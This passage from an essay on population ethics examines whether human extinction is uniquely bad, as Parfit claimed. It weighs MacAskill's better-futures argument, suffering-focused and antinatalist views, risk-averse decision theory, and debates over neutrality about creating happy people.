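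The figure is less secure if we are unsure which view is right. In one of their examples, a person gives equal weight to three views. A common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the view without limits and 0.8 on each of the two views with limits. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. They think this way of averaging is arbitrary and that better methods give the view without limits more influence, but they draw no firm conclusion. The case for a narrow target is therefore strong for someone who already accepts something like the total view, but much weaker for anyone else.

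### Is extinction still unique?

Suppose they are right, and humanity can expect a future worth 10% of the best if it survives. If the best future is worth 100 points, surviving into this one loses 90 of them, and going extinct loses the other 10. Anyone who says extinction is so bad because we would lose the best possible future has to accept that we would also lose most of that value in a mediocre future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that most of the value we stand to lose is lost in futures where humanity survives but falls short of the best.

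This doesn't refute Parfit, because the size of the second difference depends on how much value the future would have, not on how close it comes to the best possible future, and even a tenth of an astronomical amount is astronomical. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against taking a low score to mean an empty or joyless world. A common-sense utopia might score close to zero and still be far better than anything people have known, and extinction would destroy all of it. But the argument does undermine the idea that extinction is the only way to lose a utopia, or even the most likely one.

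A narrow target could still affect Parfit's comparison by changing how much value near-extinction destroys. If a great future requires a society to get many things right, a war that left the survivors more cruel or less free might ruin one factor and with it most of the value. If the war cut a single factor in half and left the others alone, half of the future's value would be gone even if the population and its technology recovered completely, so the second difference could not be greater than the first. But if humanity was heading for a mediocre future anyway, the survivors might do no worse, and they might do better if they learned something from the war.

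The future that extinction destroys may also be worse than the average future. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is worth 19% of the best one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%, but 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the future that a catastrophe cuts off is worth only 1.9% on average. They also think that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. In either case, some of the future's value would remain, and extinction would be a loss in the long run only if the human future would have been better than its replacement.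 Both estimates are guesses, and another species might take hundreds of millions of years to develop a civilization.

Unlike extinction, which is permanent, a mediocre future can improve, but flourishing is an expected value and should already include that chance. Someone who thinks our descendants will keep correcting their mistakes should put it well above 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people may aim at a narrow target and hit it, as engineers did with flight even though very few arrangements of metal can fly, but they don't expect this to happen by default. They also worry that some mistakes would become permanent, because the first people to settle space could control nearly all the resources there will ever be. The difference between extinction and a mediocre future therefore depends on how long people will still be able to change the future.

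Another reply is that we know how to reduce some risks of extinction but have little idea how to improve a civilization thousands of years from now. One participant in the discussion thread doubts that anything we do could still have effects after millions of years. MacAskill answers in the series that several events that could plausibly happen soon, such as the settlement of space or a seizure of power, would have lasting and predictable effects. On the illustrative figures, removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of the risk to survival, so reducing the shortfall would have to be 36 times as hard for the two to be equally worthwhile. Another participant suggests that since humanity will probably miss the best future anyway, looking for reliable improvements would be wiser than aiming at a single ideal. These objections are about what to do,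 so they could justify working on survival first without showing that extinction is a greater loss than a permanently mediocre future.

Other critics object to the multiplication itself. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth less than the best by a factor of 10^20, which would make flourishing astronomically more important than survival. In the version with evenly spread scores, each new factor halves the average, so about 66 factors would produce that gap. Nobody knows how to count the factors, so the model can produce almost any figure. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, although a society wise enough to get one right would probably get others right too. If five factors always rise and fall together, the average score is one in six instead of one in 32. The same critic objects that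 scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep their argument focused, not because they are very unlikely.

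## What if the future would be more bad than good?

If the future would contain more bad than good, Parfit's reasoning implies that losing that future makes extinction less bad. On the total view, a long bad future is worse than a short one, and extinction would prevent the long one.

Even a short bad future can change the ranking. Suppose the same 8 billion people each have 40 good years left, and a catastrophe kills 80% of them. The survivors are certain to recover, but everyone born later has a life as bad as today's lives are good. Together, the survivors have 64 billion good years left. Eight years of bad lives at today's population cancel those out, so if the bad future lasts longer than that, extinction is less bad than near-extinction. After Parfit's 99% war, about five months is enough. If the bad future lasts more than 40 years, extinction is also less bad than no catastrophe. Near-extinction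 is then the worst of the three outcomes, because most people die and the bad future still happens.

Critics don't have to go that far to rebut Parfit's argument. Even the weak sense requires a later future worth a few decades of good life at today's population, and a future whose good and bad cancel out isn't worth that much, however long it lasts. Critics also don't have to celebrate extinction. Knutsson (2022) starts from the view that extinction would be less bad than continued existence, and distinguishes this from wanting humanity to die out or being glad at the prospect.

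Someone might conclude that the future has negative value because they expect it to hold more suffering than happiness, or because they give suffering extra moral weight, so that even a mostly happy future can be bad overall.

### Gloomy forecasts

In a global survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people described themselves as very or quite happy, though critics such as the philosopher David Benatar think people exaggerate how happy they are. Doubts about the value of the future more often come from concern for animals.

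In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (2018), the philosopher Todd May argued that humans torment a vast number of animals and will probably torment more. He thought extinction would be a tragedy because so much that is good in human life would be lost, but that it might still leave the world better off. He called this only "a live possibility" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *NYT Guest Column*). A reply in the same month, Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018), asked why people shouldn't simply stop destroying the world. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the destruction as inevitable, but it doesn't show that people will stop.

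People also disagree about how much farm animals suffer. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, about 30 for every American. The birds grow so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in dirty litter, and many develop blisters and sores. Many writers think such a life is worse than no life at all. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk think otherwise, because the birds have plenty of food and water and only about 5% die before slaughter. Mogensen suggests that if these lives are only slightly worse than no life, the best human lives might outweigh any number of them. The version of the total view that ranks higher pleasures first allows this, but on the ordinary version, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any fixed number of excellent ones.

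Wild animals make the forecast even less certain. Over about forty years, populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% and those of marine vertebrates by 22%. If wild animals mostly have good lives, human civilization has done serious harm through this decline. But some writers think most of those lives are bad, since many species produce huge numbers of young that die almost at once, which would make the decline a benefit. Human extinction would close the farms and probably leave more animals in the wild, so whether animals would gain from it depends on how good wild lives are as well as on the end of farming.

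Digital minds could matter more than all of these. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for any conscious software we create, because people might see such software mainly as a tool. These minds would be easy to copy and might be capable of far deeper misery, or far greater joy, than any animal. This possibility makes the best futures better and the worst futures worse, but we can't infer from it which are more likely.

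But people may learn to remove suffering. The philosopher Roger Crisp recounts in *Pessimism about the Future* that Parfit thought there might be billions of years ahead in which suffering could disappear entirely. A thousand years of factory farming would be only a millionth of a billion-year future, so what matters most is how people will treat other minds once it is easy to treat them well. Greater power doesn't guarantee that they will, since the technology that relieved so much human pain also made factory farming possible. To refute Parfit's claim, someone would have to show that cruelty or neglect will probably last, and on a scale large enough to cancel nearly all the good. May's evidence about the present makes it uncertain whether the future will be good, but it doesn't show that the bad will probably be that lasting or widespread.

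A forecast can also be gloomy only about the distant future. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the impartial reasons for prolonging our species will probably eventually become reasons for ending it sooner. If so, extinction this century could still deprive humanity of a long and good history before that point.

### Giving suffering extra weight

Two people can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether it would be good. Suppose it will contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If the two count equally, the future is worth 80. If suffering counts ten times as much, the future is worth 100 − 200 = −100. On the second view, the future is good only if it contains more than ten times as much happiness as suffering. Cutting the suffering from 20 units to 5 would make the future worth 50 on that view, so predictions about how much happiness and suffering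 there will be still matter to someone who weights suffering heavily.

Negative utilitarianism goes further and gives happiness no weight. On this view, one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, however much joy comes with it. The view goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper's claim that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, although Popper later rejected this reading of his claim. In 1958 J. J. C. Smart asked readers to imagine a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on, so it seems a negative utilitarian must say that their deaths would be better. This is still the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, a theory few philosophers now take seriously.

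Mogensen points out that the weapon in Smart's argument would end human suffering but not animal suffering. Negative utilitarianism clearly favours the end of all sentient life, but whether it favours human extinction depends on how much people would have helped or harmed other creatures. If our descendants would have relieved an enormous amount of suffering in the wild, a negative utilitarian could agree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad, though for different reasons. To show that human extinction is the lesser evil, a negative utilitarian has to defend both the moral theory and a forecast that a world without people would contain less suffering.

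### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Crisp considers the more moderate view that happiness counts but can't make up for the worst suffering. He imagines an asteroid that would instantly kill every sentient being on Earth and prevent sentient life from evolving again. Optimists think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good overall, and agnostics don't know. Crisp argues only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two.

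In a short 2021 article for the *New Statesman*, Crisp borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. Imagine that God offers you the chance to live through every experience, painful and pleasant, that will occur if the asteroid misses. Crisp says he wouldn't jump at the offer. People who aren't in pain usually think of the good things that extinction would take away, and the test makes them consider the agony as well.

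Crisp's main argument starts from a comparison of pains. Many people would say that a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore hangnail. If one kind of pain can be worse than any amount of another, Crisp sees no reason to rule out a pain so bad that no amount of good could outweigh it. He thinks an hour of torture by electric shock could plausibly be that bad, and the future will contain far more than one such hour.

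Critics answer by imagining a series of hours of pain, from a hangnail to torture, each only slightly worse than the one before. If no amount of happiness could outweigh the torture, then somewhere in the series there must be an hour that no happiness could outweigh, right after a slightly milder one that enough happiness could. Crisp replies in *Pessimism about the Future* that agony has a quality that milder pain lacks, and that we can recognise it without knowing exactly where it begins, just as we can recognise a bald head without knowing how many hairs make the difference. This explains why the boundary might be hard to find, but not how such a small change in pain could make such a vast difference in value, which is what the critics find hard to believe.

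A second objection is that the hour of torture could be divided into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered across an immensely long and happy life. Choosing death to avoid a brief stab of pain every few years or centuries seems a mistake. Crisp answers that the seconds may together be as bad as the hour, and that we fail to grasp the total. He also points out that torture involves dread, humiliation and despair, which we can understand only by imagining the experience as it unfolds. His second answer is more convincing, but it implies that scattered seconds of pain could be less bad than an hour of torture.

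Crisp also doubts that most of us are in a position to judge. Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina, thought the pain impossible to convey. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, found that she couldn't recall her pain once it had passed. These accounts give us reason to suspect that people underestimate agony, but they don't show that nothing could outweigh it. Crisp grants that there might equally be an experience so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, though he finds this less plausible.

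If some suffering can't be compensated for, Parfit's hope that people will eventually abolish suffering isn't enough, because no later joy could make up for the torture that happened first. The view would defeat Parfit's claim about any realistic future, provided that human extinction reduced the amount of such suffering. The asteroid does this by killing every sentient creature, but a war that killed only humans would not reduce the agony of wild animals. Crisp doesn't claim that the view is true. He sets out to show only that it is an open question whether extinction would be bad, and for that it is enough if the view is as reasonable as the alternatives.

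### Is coming into existence always a harm?

Benatar reaches a more extreme conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), where he argues that nobody benefits from being born. The argument has five steps:

1. When a person exists, their pain is bad for them and their pleasure is good.
2. When a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it.
3. The absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it.
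4. Compared with never existing, the pain in a life is therefore a disadvantage, but the pleasure is not an advantage.
5. Every life contains some pain, so coming into existence is always a harm.

Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, or no conscious life at all. Roberts (2025) explains in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that antinatalists like Benatar hold that we ought to choose extinction even if future people would be happy and would harm nobody else. On their view, even a utopia in which each person stubbed a toe once would be worse than no future.

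Mogensen accepts the first four steps for the sake of argument but disputes the last, which assumes that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. He tests this assumption by imagining a person who lives for two periods. In one possible life, the person has a mild pleasure worth 1 in each period and never suffers. Benatar says that such a life is no worse than never existing. In another, the person has a joy worth 5 in the first period and a minor pain worth −1 in the second. The second life seems clearly better than the first, because the extra joy far outweighs the pain. But if it is better than a life that is no worse than never existing, it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that pain at one time can ever be worth bearing for greater happiness at another.

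That implication is hard to accept, and it makes Benatar's argument a weak basis for calling extinction the lesser evil. But the third step can still hold despite the objection. If missing pleasure is no loss when nobody exists to miss it, the happy lives that extinction prevents may not count against extinction. This idea is close to the procreation asymmetry, and it is a problem for Parfit's argument without implying that the future would be bad.

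### Is survival too great a gamble?

A person might expect the future to be good and still think the risk of a terrible one is too great. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2024) uses this idea to challenge people who want to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future. His model has four possible futures and measures the value of each in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

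| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling in length or quality | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the expected value of survival is strongly positive, at about 10^14 years. But Pettigrew thinks a rational person may give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability. In an earlier version of the paper, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 species compared with 49, but refusing it seems perfectly reasonable.

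A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows for this. It values a gamble by starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the birdwatcher's gamble is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, well below 49.

Squaring cuts the weight of the long happy future from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion and roughly doubles the weight of the long miserable one, to 2 in 10 million. The miserable future now has about 2,000 times the weight of the happy one, and extinction comes out ahead of survival. According to Mogensen, much milder caution gives the same result, as long as the chooser raises probabilities to a power of about 1.38 or more. A birdwatcher that cautious would swap the even chance of 100 species for a guaranteed 39.

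Pettigrew argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose this way. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight on a rope. Five want to continue to the summit and three would rather turn back than risk serious injury, but the leader has to decide without asking them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that when a choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since our choices affect enormous numbers of future people, many of them probably cautious, everyone may have reason to prefer extinction. Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. He leaves open whether the mistake is in the ethics he borrows from people who want to protect the far future.

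In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, published in the same issue of *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that the climber has a simpler reason to turn back, which is to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. They also argue that we can't defer to future people's attitudes to risk when our choices determine who those people will be. This is a version of the non-identity problem.

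They illustrate it with someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's settled thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. If the parent has the cautious child, that child's attitude to risk favours having waited. If the parent waits, the risk-loving child's attitude favours having taken the gamble on the first child, so whichever choice the parent makes, the other would have been right.

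One solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we took it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that this could require a parent to move to a hectic city just because children there grow up bolder and rate a gamble more highly. The child would face the same gamble anywhere, and life in the city would be slightly worse for the child whether or not the gamble paid off.

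Mogensen (2024) makes a related objection in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. If we respect people's attitudes to risk, we should ask how good a gamble is for each person. Pettigrew's method instead combines everyone's attitudes to risk into one and applies it to total wellbeing, so it can rank two options equally even when everyone affected prefers the same one. But we can't ask how good a gamble is for people who might never exist, because they have no level of wellbeing in the outcomes where they don't exist. Pettigrew has replied that we need to justify to the people affected only our attitude to risk, not our final choice. Mogensen thinks it would still be disrespectful to choose an option that all of them liked less.

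These replies weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people, but they don't affect someone who is cautious anyway. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh tell that person to work against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent tyranny, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, turning a given chance of misery into a chance of a good future is better than turning it into a chance of extinction. Trying to bring about extinction could also backfire. Almost nobody expects everyone to choose to stop having children, and the more realistic means, such as war or engineered disease, could leave survivors in a worse world.

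Extinction is also a gamble. Pettigrew argues that counting animals and digital minds wouldn't change much, because they add to both the best and the worst futures. Mogensen replies in his earlier paper that counting them also makes it uncertain how good or bad the world would be after humanity. Wild animals would live on, and another technological species, or an AI system that had killed us, might take our place. Our survival may be less risky because we know more about our own values than about those of a successor.

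Even if all these replies failed, Pettigrew's argument would not refute Parfit's claim, because it is about what to choose and Parfit's claim is about what is worse. On Pettigrew's figures, if humanity were certain to recover from a war that killed 99% of people, the expected loss from killing the last 1% would be about 300 times the expected loss from killing the first 99%. To refute Parfit, Pettigrew's followers would have to show that risk affects how good an uncertain future is, and not only whether a cautious person may gamble on it.

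## Is it a loss if happy people never exist?

Extinction could prevent a wonderful future without cutting anyone's life short. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagined that we learn how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of these people dies. Nobody has died early, and the people who would have come later never exist, so they can't be disappointed. Parfit still thought this outcome much worse than survival, but he admitted that the opposite view isn't obviously mistaken, since we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

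That doubt could undermine the fourth premise of the argument that extinction is uniquely bad: an outcome is worse when people who would have had good lives never exist.

### Neutral about making happy people

When a government makes its roads safer, the people it saves go on to have children, many of whom have children of their own. The total wellbeing of these descendants is usually far greater than that of the people saved. Yet, as Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?*, economists ignore the descendants when they put a value on road safety, and most of us would do the same. He traces this omission to the neutrality intuition, the thought that adding a person with a good life does not in itself make the world better or worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson put it in a slogan, saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

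Neutrality concerns only the new person's own wellbeing. A child's effects on other people, such as delighting its parents or crowding its neighbours, still count. Broome considers whether crowding could explain the whole intuition, since each new person leaves less for everyone else. He replies that people already alive use up resources too, so if crowding were the reason, we should be glad to be rid of them. Instead, we work hard to keep them alive.

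Few people are neutral about every possible life. Broome describes a neutral range of wellbeing, which begins somewhere above a life full of suffering and may or may not have an upper limit. If it has no upper limit, the view is close to the procreation asymmetry, the claim that a bad life is a reason against creating someone, but a good life is no reason for it. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a couple who know that any child they have will suffer from a disease that makes life short and terribly painful. Most of us think it would be wrong for them to have a child. But most of us think a couple who could have a happy child does nothing wrong by choosing not to.

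Either idea would remove most of the second difference. If recovery from Parfit's 99% war is certain and leads to Bostrom's future of a billion people for a billion years, the second difference is about 10^18 years of good life on the total view. If the happiness of people not yet born doesn't count, the second difference is only the 3.2 billion years that the last 80 million people had left. The first difference is then 99 times the second, and extinction isn't uniquely bad even in the weak sense.

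The asymmetry might even reverse the ranking. Suppose one future life in a hundred is as bad as today's lives are good. If the future population is the size of today's, that adds 80 million bad years every year, which would cancel the survivors' 3.2 billion good years after 40 years. If the happiness of the other 99% can't make up for this, extinction is less bad than near-extinction if the future lasts more than 40 years.

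In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome notes that many people who feel neutral about changes in population also think extinction would be very bad. These two intuitions conflict, because extinction is just an extreme fall in population.

### The infertility pill

McMahan (2025) keeps the intuition about extinction and rejects neutrality. In the abstract of his lecture *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*, he grants that extinction would frustrate the interests of people alive at the time. But he argues that if extinction is as bad as many of us think, the main reason must be the vast number of very good lives that nobody will live.

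To isolate that reason, McMahan borrows a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A pill would make everyone now alive as well off as possible, but also infertile. Roberts, who replied to McMahan in a draft conference paper in 2025, adds numbers. If people don't take the pill, everyone alive has a wellbeing of 8, and a great many later people have 10. If everyone takes it, everyone alive has 10 and nobody comes after them. The pill is better for everyone alive at the time. If taking it would still make things worse, as McMahan believes, the explanation has to refer to the people who would never exist.

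Roberts finds three claims in McMahan's explanation:

1. Merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and not only because their wellbeing would add to a total.
2. They matter even in outcomes where they never exist.
3. Coming into existence with a happy life is a benefit to the person who has it.

Roberts accepts all three. For the second, she gives an example in which a man has a wellbeing of 10 and a certain woman never exists. If she did exist, he could have 12 by keeping her as a slave with a wellbeing of 1, or they could have 5 each. It is fine for him to have 10 when he could have had 12, because of how badly the woman would have fared. So she matters even in the outcome where she never exists.

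McMahan and Roberts differ slightly over the third claim. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) argues that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. He reasons that if existence were better for them, never existing would be worse for them, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. Roberts thinks existence can be better for a person than never existing.

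Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, gives an argument for her view. Suppose that whether something is a person depends on whether it has enough of some property that comes in degrees, such as a mental capacity. In one case, a being has barely enough for a single second and is then destroyed, so a person, Lucy, dies and loses 80 years of good life. In the other case, the being has very slightly too little, so Lucy never exists. If never existing can't be worse for anyone, the first case involves a terrible loss for Lucy and the second involves no loss, although the two are almost identical. The gap is even larger if the loss is 1,080 years instead of 80. Pummer finds this implausible, but grants that not everyone does.

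Even if Pummer is right, that doesn't settle whether extinction is bad. Roberts agrees that Lucy loses something by never existing, but denies that the loss makes the world worse.

### The missing fourth claim

Roberts argues that McMahan needs a fourth claim, which is that a person's loss counts against an outcome to roughly the same degree whether or not the person ever exists in it. The first three claims establish that possible people matter, but not that all their losses matter.

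Roberts proposes a rival principle, the loss distinction thesis. Under this thesis, a person's loss in an outcome counts against that outcome only if the person exists in it at some time. Ordinary losses, such as being hit by a car or being born with an avoidable burden, count in full. Never existing is what she calls an existential loss, which does not count against the outcome at all.

To show that the thesis is at least credible, she imagines holding a bobcat kitten and leaving it to a miserable fate. That plainly makes the world worse, but it is far less clear that the world is worse in the same way because some other kitten was never born. She also could not make up for neglecting the first kitten by creating twenty happy ones.

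A middle position is to count existential losses but give them less weight than ordinary ones. Roberts objects that people who hold this view rarely say how many existential losses it would take to outweigh an ordinary one. If twenty unborn kittens don't outweigh one neglected kitten, it's unclear whether thirty or forty would.

McMahan has considered such a discount. In one of his examples, we can either let a person who will exist anyway live to 80 instead of 60, or ensure that a child who will live to 80 is born instead of a different child who would live to 60. If we choose the second, the person who dies at 60 can fairly complain that we could have given them another twenty years. If we choose the first, nobody can complain, because the child who lives to 60 would otherwise never have existed. McMahan takes this as some evidence that benefits matter more when going without them would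 be worse for someone.

But a discount would have to be enormous to defeat Parfit's claim about a very long future. Giving existential losses less weight has the same effect as lowering the quality of future lives, so with Bostrom's long future and certain recovery, the weak claim would still hold at a weight of one millionth. The size of the discount matters much more if the future is short. If only 30 billion more people would live, for 80 years each, a year lost to them would have to count for about 13% of an ordinary lost year to support even the weak claim.

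This arithmetic also helps with a dilemma that, according to Roberts, McMahan raises at the end of his paper. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction will be weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. But even a weak reason may add up to a strong reason to prevent extinction if it applies to 10^16 people. A couple can easily have stronger reasons not to have a child, while humanity may not have strong enough reasons to take Glover's pill. Roberts's thesis rules out this reply only because it gives existential losses no weight.

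### Are the happy child and the miserable child alike?

McMahan's parity argument starts from a child whose life would be miserable. We think it is better, for the child's sake, not to create this child, even though the child will then never exist. So we can't disregard a happy child on the grounds that the child is merely possible, or would never exist to miss anything, because both are equally true of the miserable child.

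Roberts agrees that both children matter and that a great deal is at stake for both, but she denies that the two cases match completely. The miserable child suffers a loss in the outcome where that child exists, so the loss counts against that outcome, while the happy child suffers a loss only in the outcome where that child never exists, so it doesn't count. McMahan can't just assume that this distinction is false, because the dispute is about whether the happy child's loss counts.

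This reply shows that the asymmetry is consistent, but it doesn't explain why it should matter where a loss falls. McMahan (2024) makes a similar point in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, a comment on the philosopher Christopher Belshaw. If there is a reason to prevent suffering even when the sufferer doesn't yet exist, he asks, why isn't there at least a much weaker reason to produce happiness? Within a single life, we all accept some suffering for greater goods, such as a debilitating operation that lets us live longer. McMahan defends a weaker asymmetry, on which there is a reason to create happy people, but it is weaker than the reason not to create equally unhappy ones.

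Roberts's best answer appeals to what parents owe their children. People don't have to have children, but if they do, they should make things better for them and not worse. She supports this with a wider principle, the existence condition, according to which one outcome can be worse than another only if somebody who exists in the worse one could have been better off in some available outcome.

That principle has trouble with a case of Parfit's. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a good life but die at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think not waiting would be worse. But the first child could not have lived longer, so on the existence condition, having that child seems no worse. Parfit applies the same reasoning to a cheap energy policy that causes deadly floods and heat waves centuries later. A different policy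 would have led to different people being born, so even the people killed are no worse off than if we had chosen otherwise, yet it is very hard to believe that the policy makes nothing worse.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that nothing is worse unless it is worse for someone. They are weaker evidence against neutrality, because Clare is choosing which child to have, not whether to have one. A person can think that if somebody is going to be born, it should be the one with the longer life, without thinking that the world needs another person. Frick tries to reconcile the asymmetry with cases like Clare's in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. Pummer (2024) attempts the same in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* by distinguishing two kinds of reason. The suffering in a life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in a life can permit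 us to create it but never requires us to. On Pummer's view, if we create anyone, we may be required to create the people who would suffer less, but we are not required to create anyone.

### The distant planet

McMahan's other main argument concerns a choice to populate a distant planet, where a huge number of people would have good lives and a much smaller number would have lives that are not worth living. In Roberts's version, the happy people each have a wellbeing of 10 and the miserable people each have −10. If misery counts against creating people and happiness doesn't count in favour, it seems we must leave the planet empty. McMahan finds that unacceptable, so he rejects the half of the asymmetry that concerns happy people.

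Roberts agrees that we may populate the planet, but for a different reason. She considers the choice separately for each possible person, who has a very good chance of a happy life and a small chance of a miserable one. She compares this with a parent whose child's wellbeing will be exactly zero unless the parent takes a gamble that will very probably make the child's life much better but might make it terrible. The parent may take the gamble because it is a good one for the child. Likewise, populating the planet is a good gamble for everyone who might live there, so justifying it doesn't require using one person's happiness to make up for another's misery.

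This explains well why creating people is permissible, but Parfit's claim is about which outcome is worse. Once the population is large enough, the miserable people are certain to exist, so Roberts reaches the startling conclusion that the populated planet is a worse outcome than the empty one, even though we may choose it. Any realistic future will also include some miserable lives, so if nobody now alive were affected either way, her ranking would make a wonderful future worse than none. She doesn't share Benatar's belief that coming into existence is always a harm, but her conclusion here is close to his.

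McMahan's position also has a problem. If the absence of future people is the worst thing that could happen, the living may have to give up a great deal to prevent it. In the pill case, they each give up only 2 units of wellbeing, but Roberts worries that the same reasoning would justify making life far worse for everyone alive in exchange for a tiny chance that humanity survives forever. That worry also applies to the total view.

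### Broome's three outcomes

Broome finds neutrality attractive but thinks it can't be true as a claim about the goodness of outcomes. Mogensen restates Broome's two-stage argument using two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, as examples.

Suppose first that "neutral" means "equally good". Afryea has a wellbeing of 5 in all three outcomes. Beom-seok never exists in the first outcome, has a wellbeing of 5 in the second and has 6 in the third. If adding Beom-seok is neutral, the second and third outcomes are each exactly as good as the first, so they are as good as each other. But the third is better than the second, because it is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea.

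A defender can answer that "neutral" means something looser. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Perhaps neither option was better, but they weren't exactly equal either, because the values were too different to weigh precisely. If adding a person is neutral in this sense, the first stage of Broome's argument fails. His second stage addresses this looser reading.

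| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is A with Beom-seok added, so by neutrality B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people exist, the total is higher and they share it equally. So C is not worse than A either. If it were, B would also be worse than A, because B is worse than C. But C differs from A only in that Afryea has lost something, which is bad, and Beom-seok exists, which is supposed to be neutral. It is hard to explain how a bad change and a neutral one can add up to a change that isn't bad.

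Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can swallow up bad things. It can also swallow up good things. Suppose Afryea gains by Beom-seok's arrival, so that she has 6 and he has 1. It would be better if both had 5, but by neutrality that outcome isn't better than A. So the outcome in which Afryea gains isn't better than A either.

This makes neutrality harder to accept for someone thinking about extinction. If the last 80 million people survive Parfit's war and rebuild, their survival is good for them, but it also adds billions of supposedly neutral lives. On the greedy reading, those lives may cancel the good of the survivors' own years, so that near-extinction is no better than extinction. The second difference might then have no definite size. According to Harvard University's lecture summary, *John Broome, "Weighing Lives"*, greedy neutrality could overwhelm our moral assessment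 of any policy that affects population. Broome concludes that we should give up neutrality as a view about value. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that neutrality can be defended if we interpret it correctly.

### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

Greedy neutrality also weakens an argument that the asymmetry favours extinction. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that among the billions of people the last generation could create, a few would surely be miserable. On this view, their misery would be a reason not to create these billions, and the happiness of the rest would not offset it, so it would be better to let humanity die out.

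Mogensen answers that this argument assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing always add up to a bad thing. As Broome's example shows, anyone who accepts the asymmetry already has a strong reason to reject that assumption. Mogensen also gives a direct counterexample with a third person, Csaba:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
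| F | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that D isn't better than E. F seems better than E, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. So D isn't better than F, even though F adds a person whose life isn't worth living. The same reasoning can apply to a future that contains some miserable people and many happy ones.

Roberts can resist this. Her neutrality applies only when no available outcome is better for any of the people added. In E, Csaba has 1 but could have had 5 in F, so she can say that E is worse than D. She can answer Broome in the same way, because Beom-seok has 1 in B but could have had 4 in C. The drawback is that whether B is worse than A now depends on whether C is available. Johann Frick similarly proposes that B is worse when C is available, because choosing B would be unjust to Beom-seok. Mogensen objects that the three outcomes might arise naturally, with nobody choosing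 between them. It is hard to see why a comparison between two states of the world should change because someone could have brought about a third.

Mogensen's argument shows only that the asymmetry doesn't make extinction preferable. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can't use the happy lives that extinction prevents as a reason to call it worse. They need another reason, such as the value of humanity itself, which Frick considers in *On the survival of humanity* (2020). Even that may not be enough, because greedy neutrality could cancel it out too.

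### Two strains of flu

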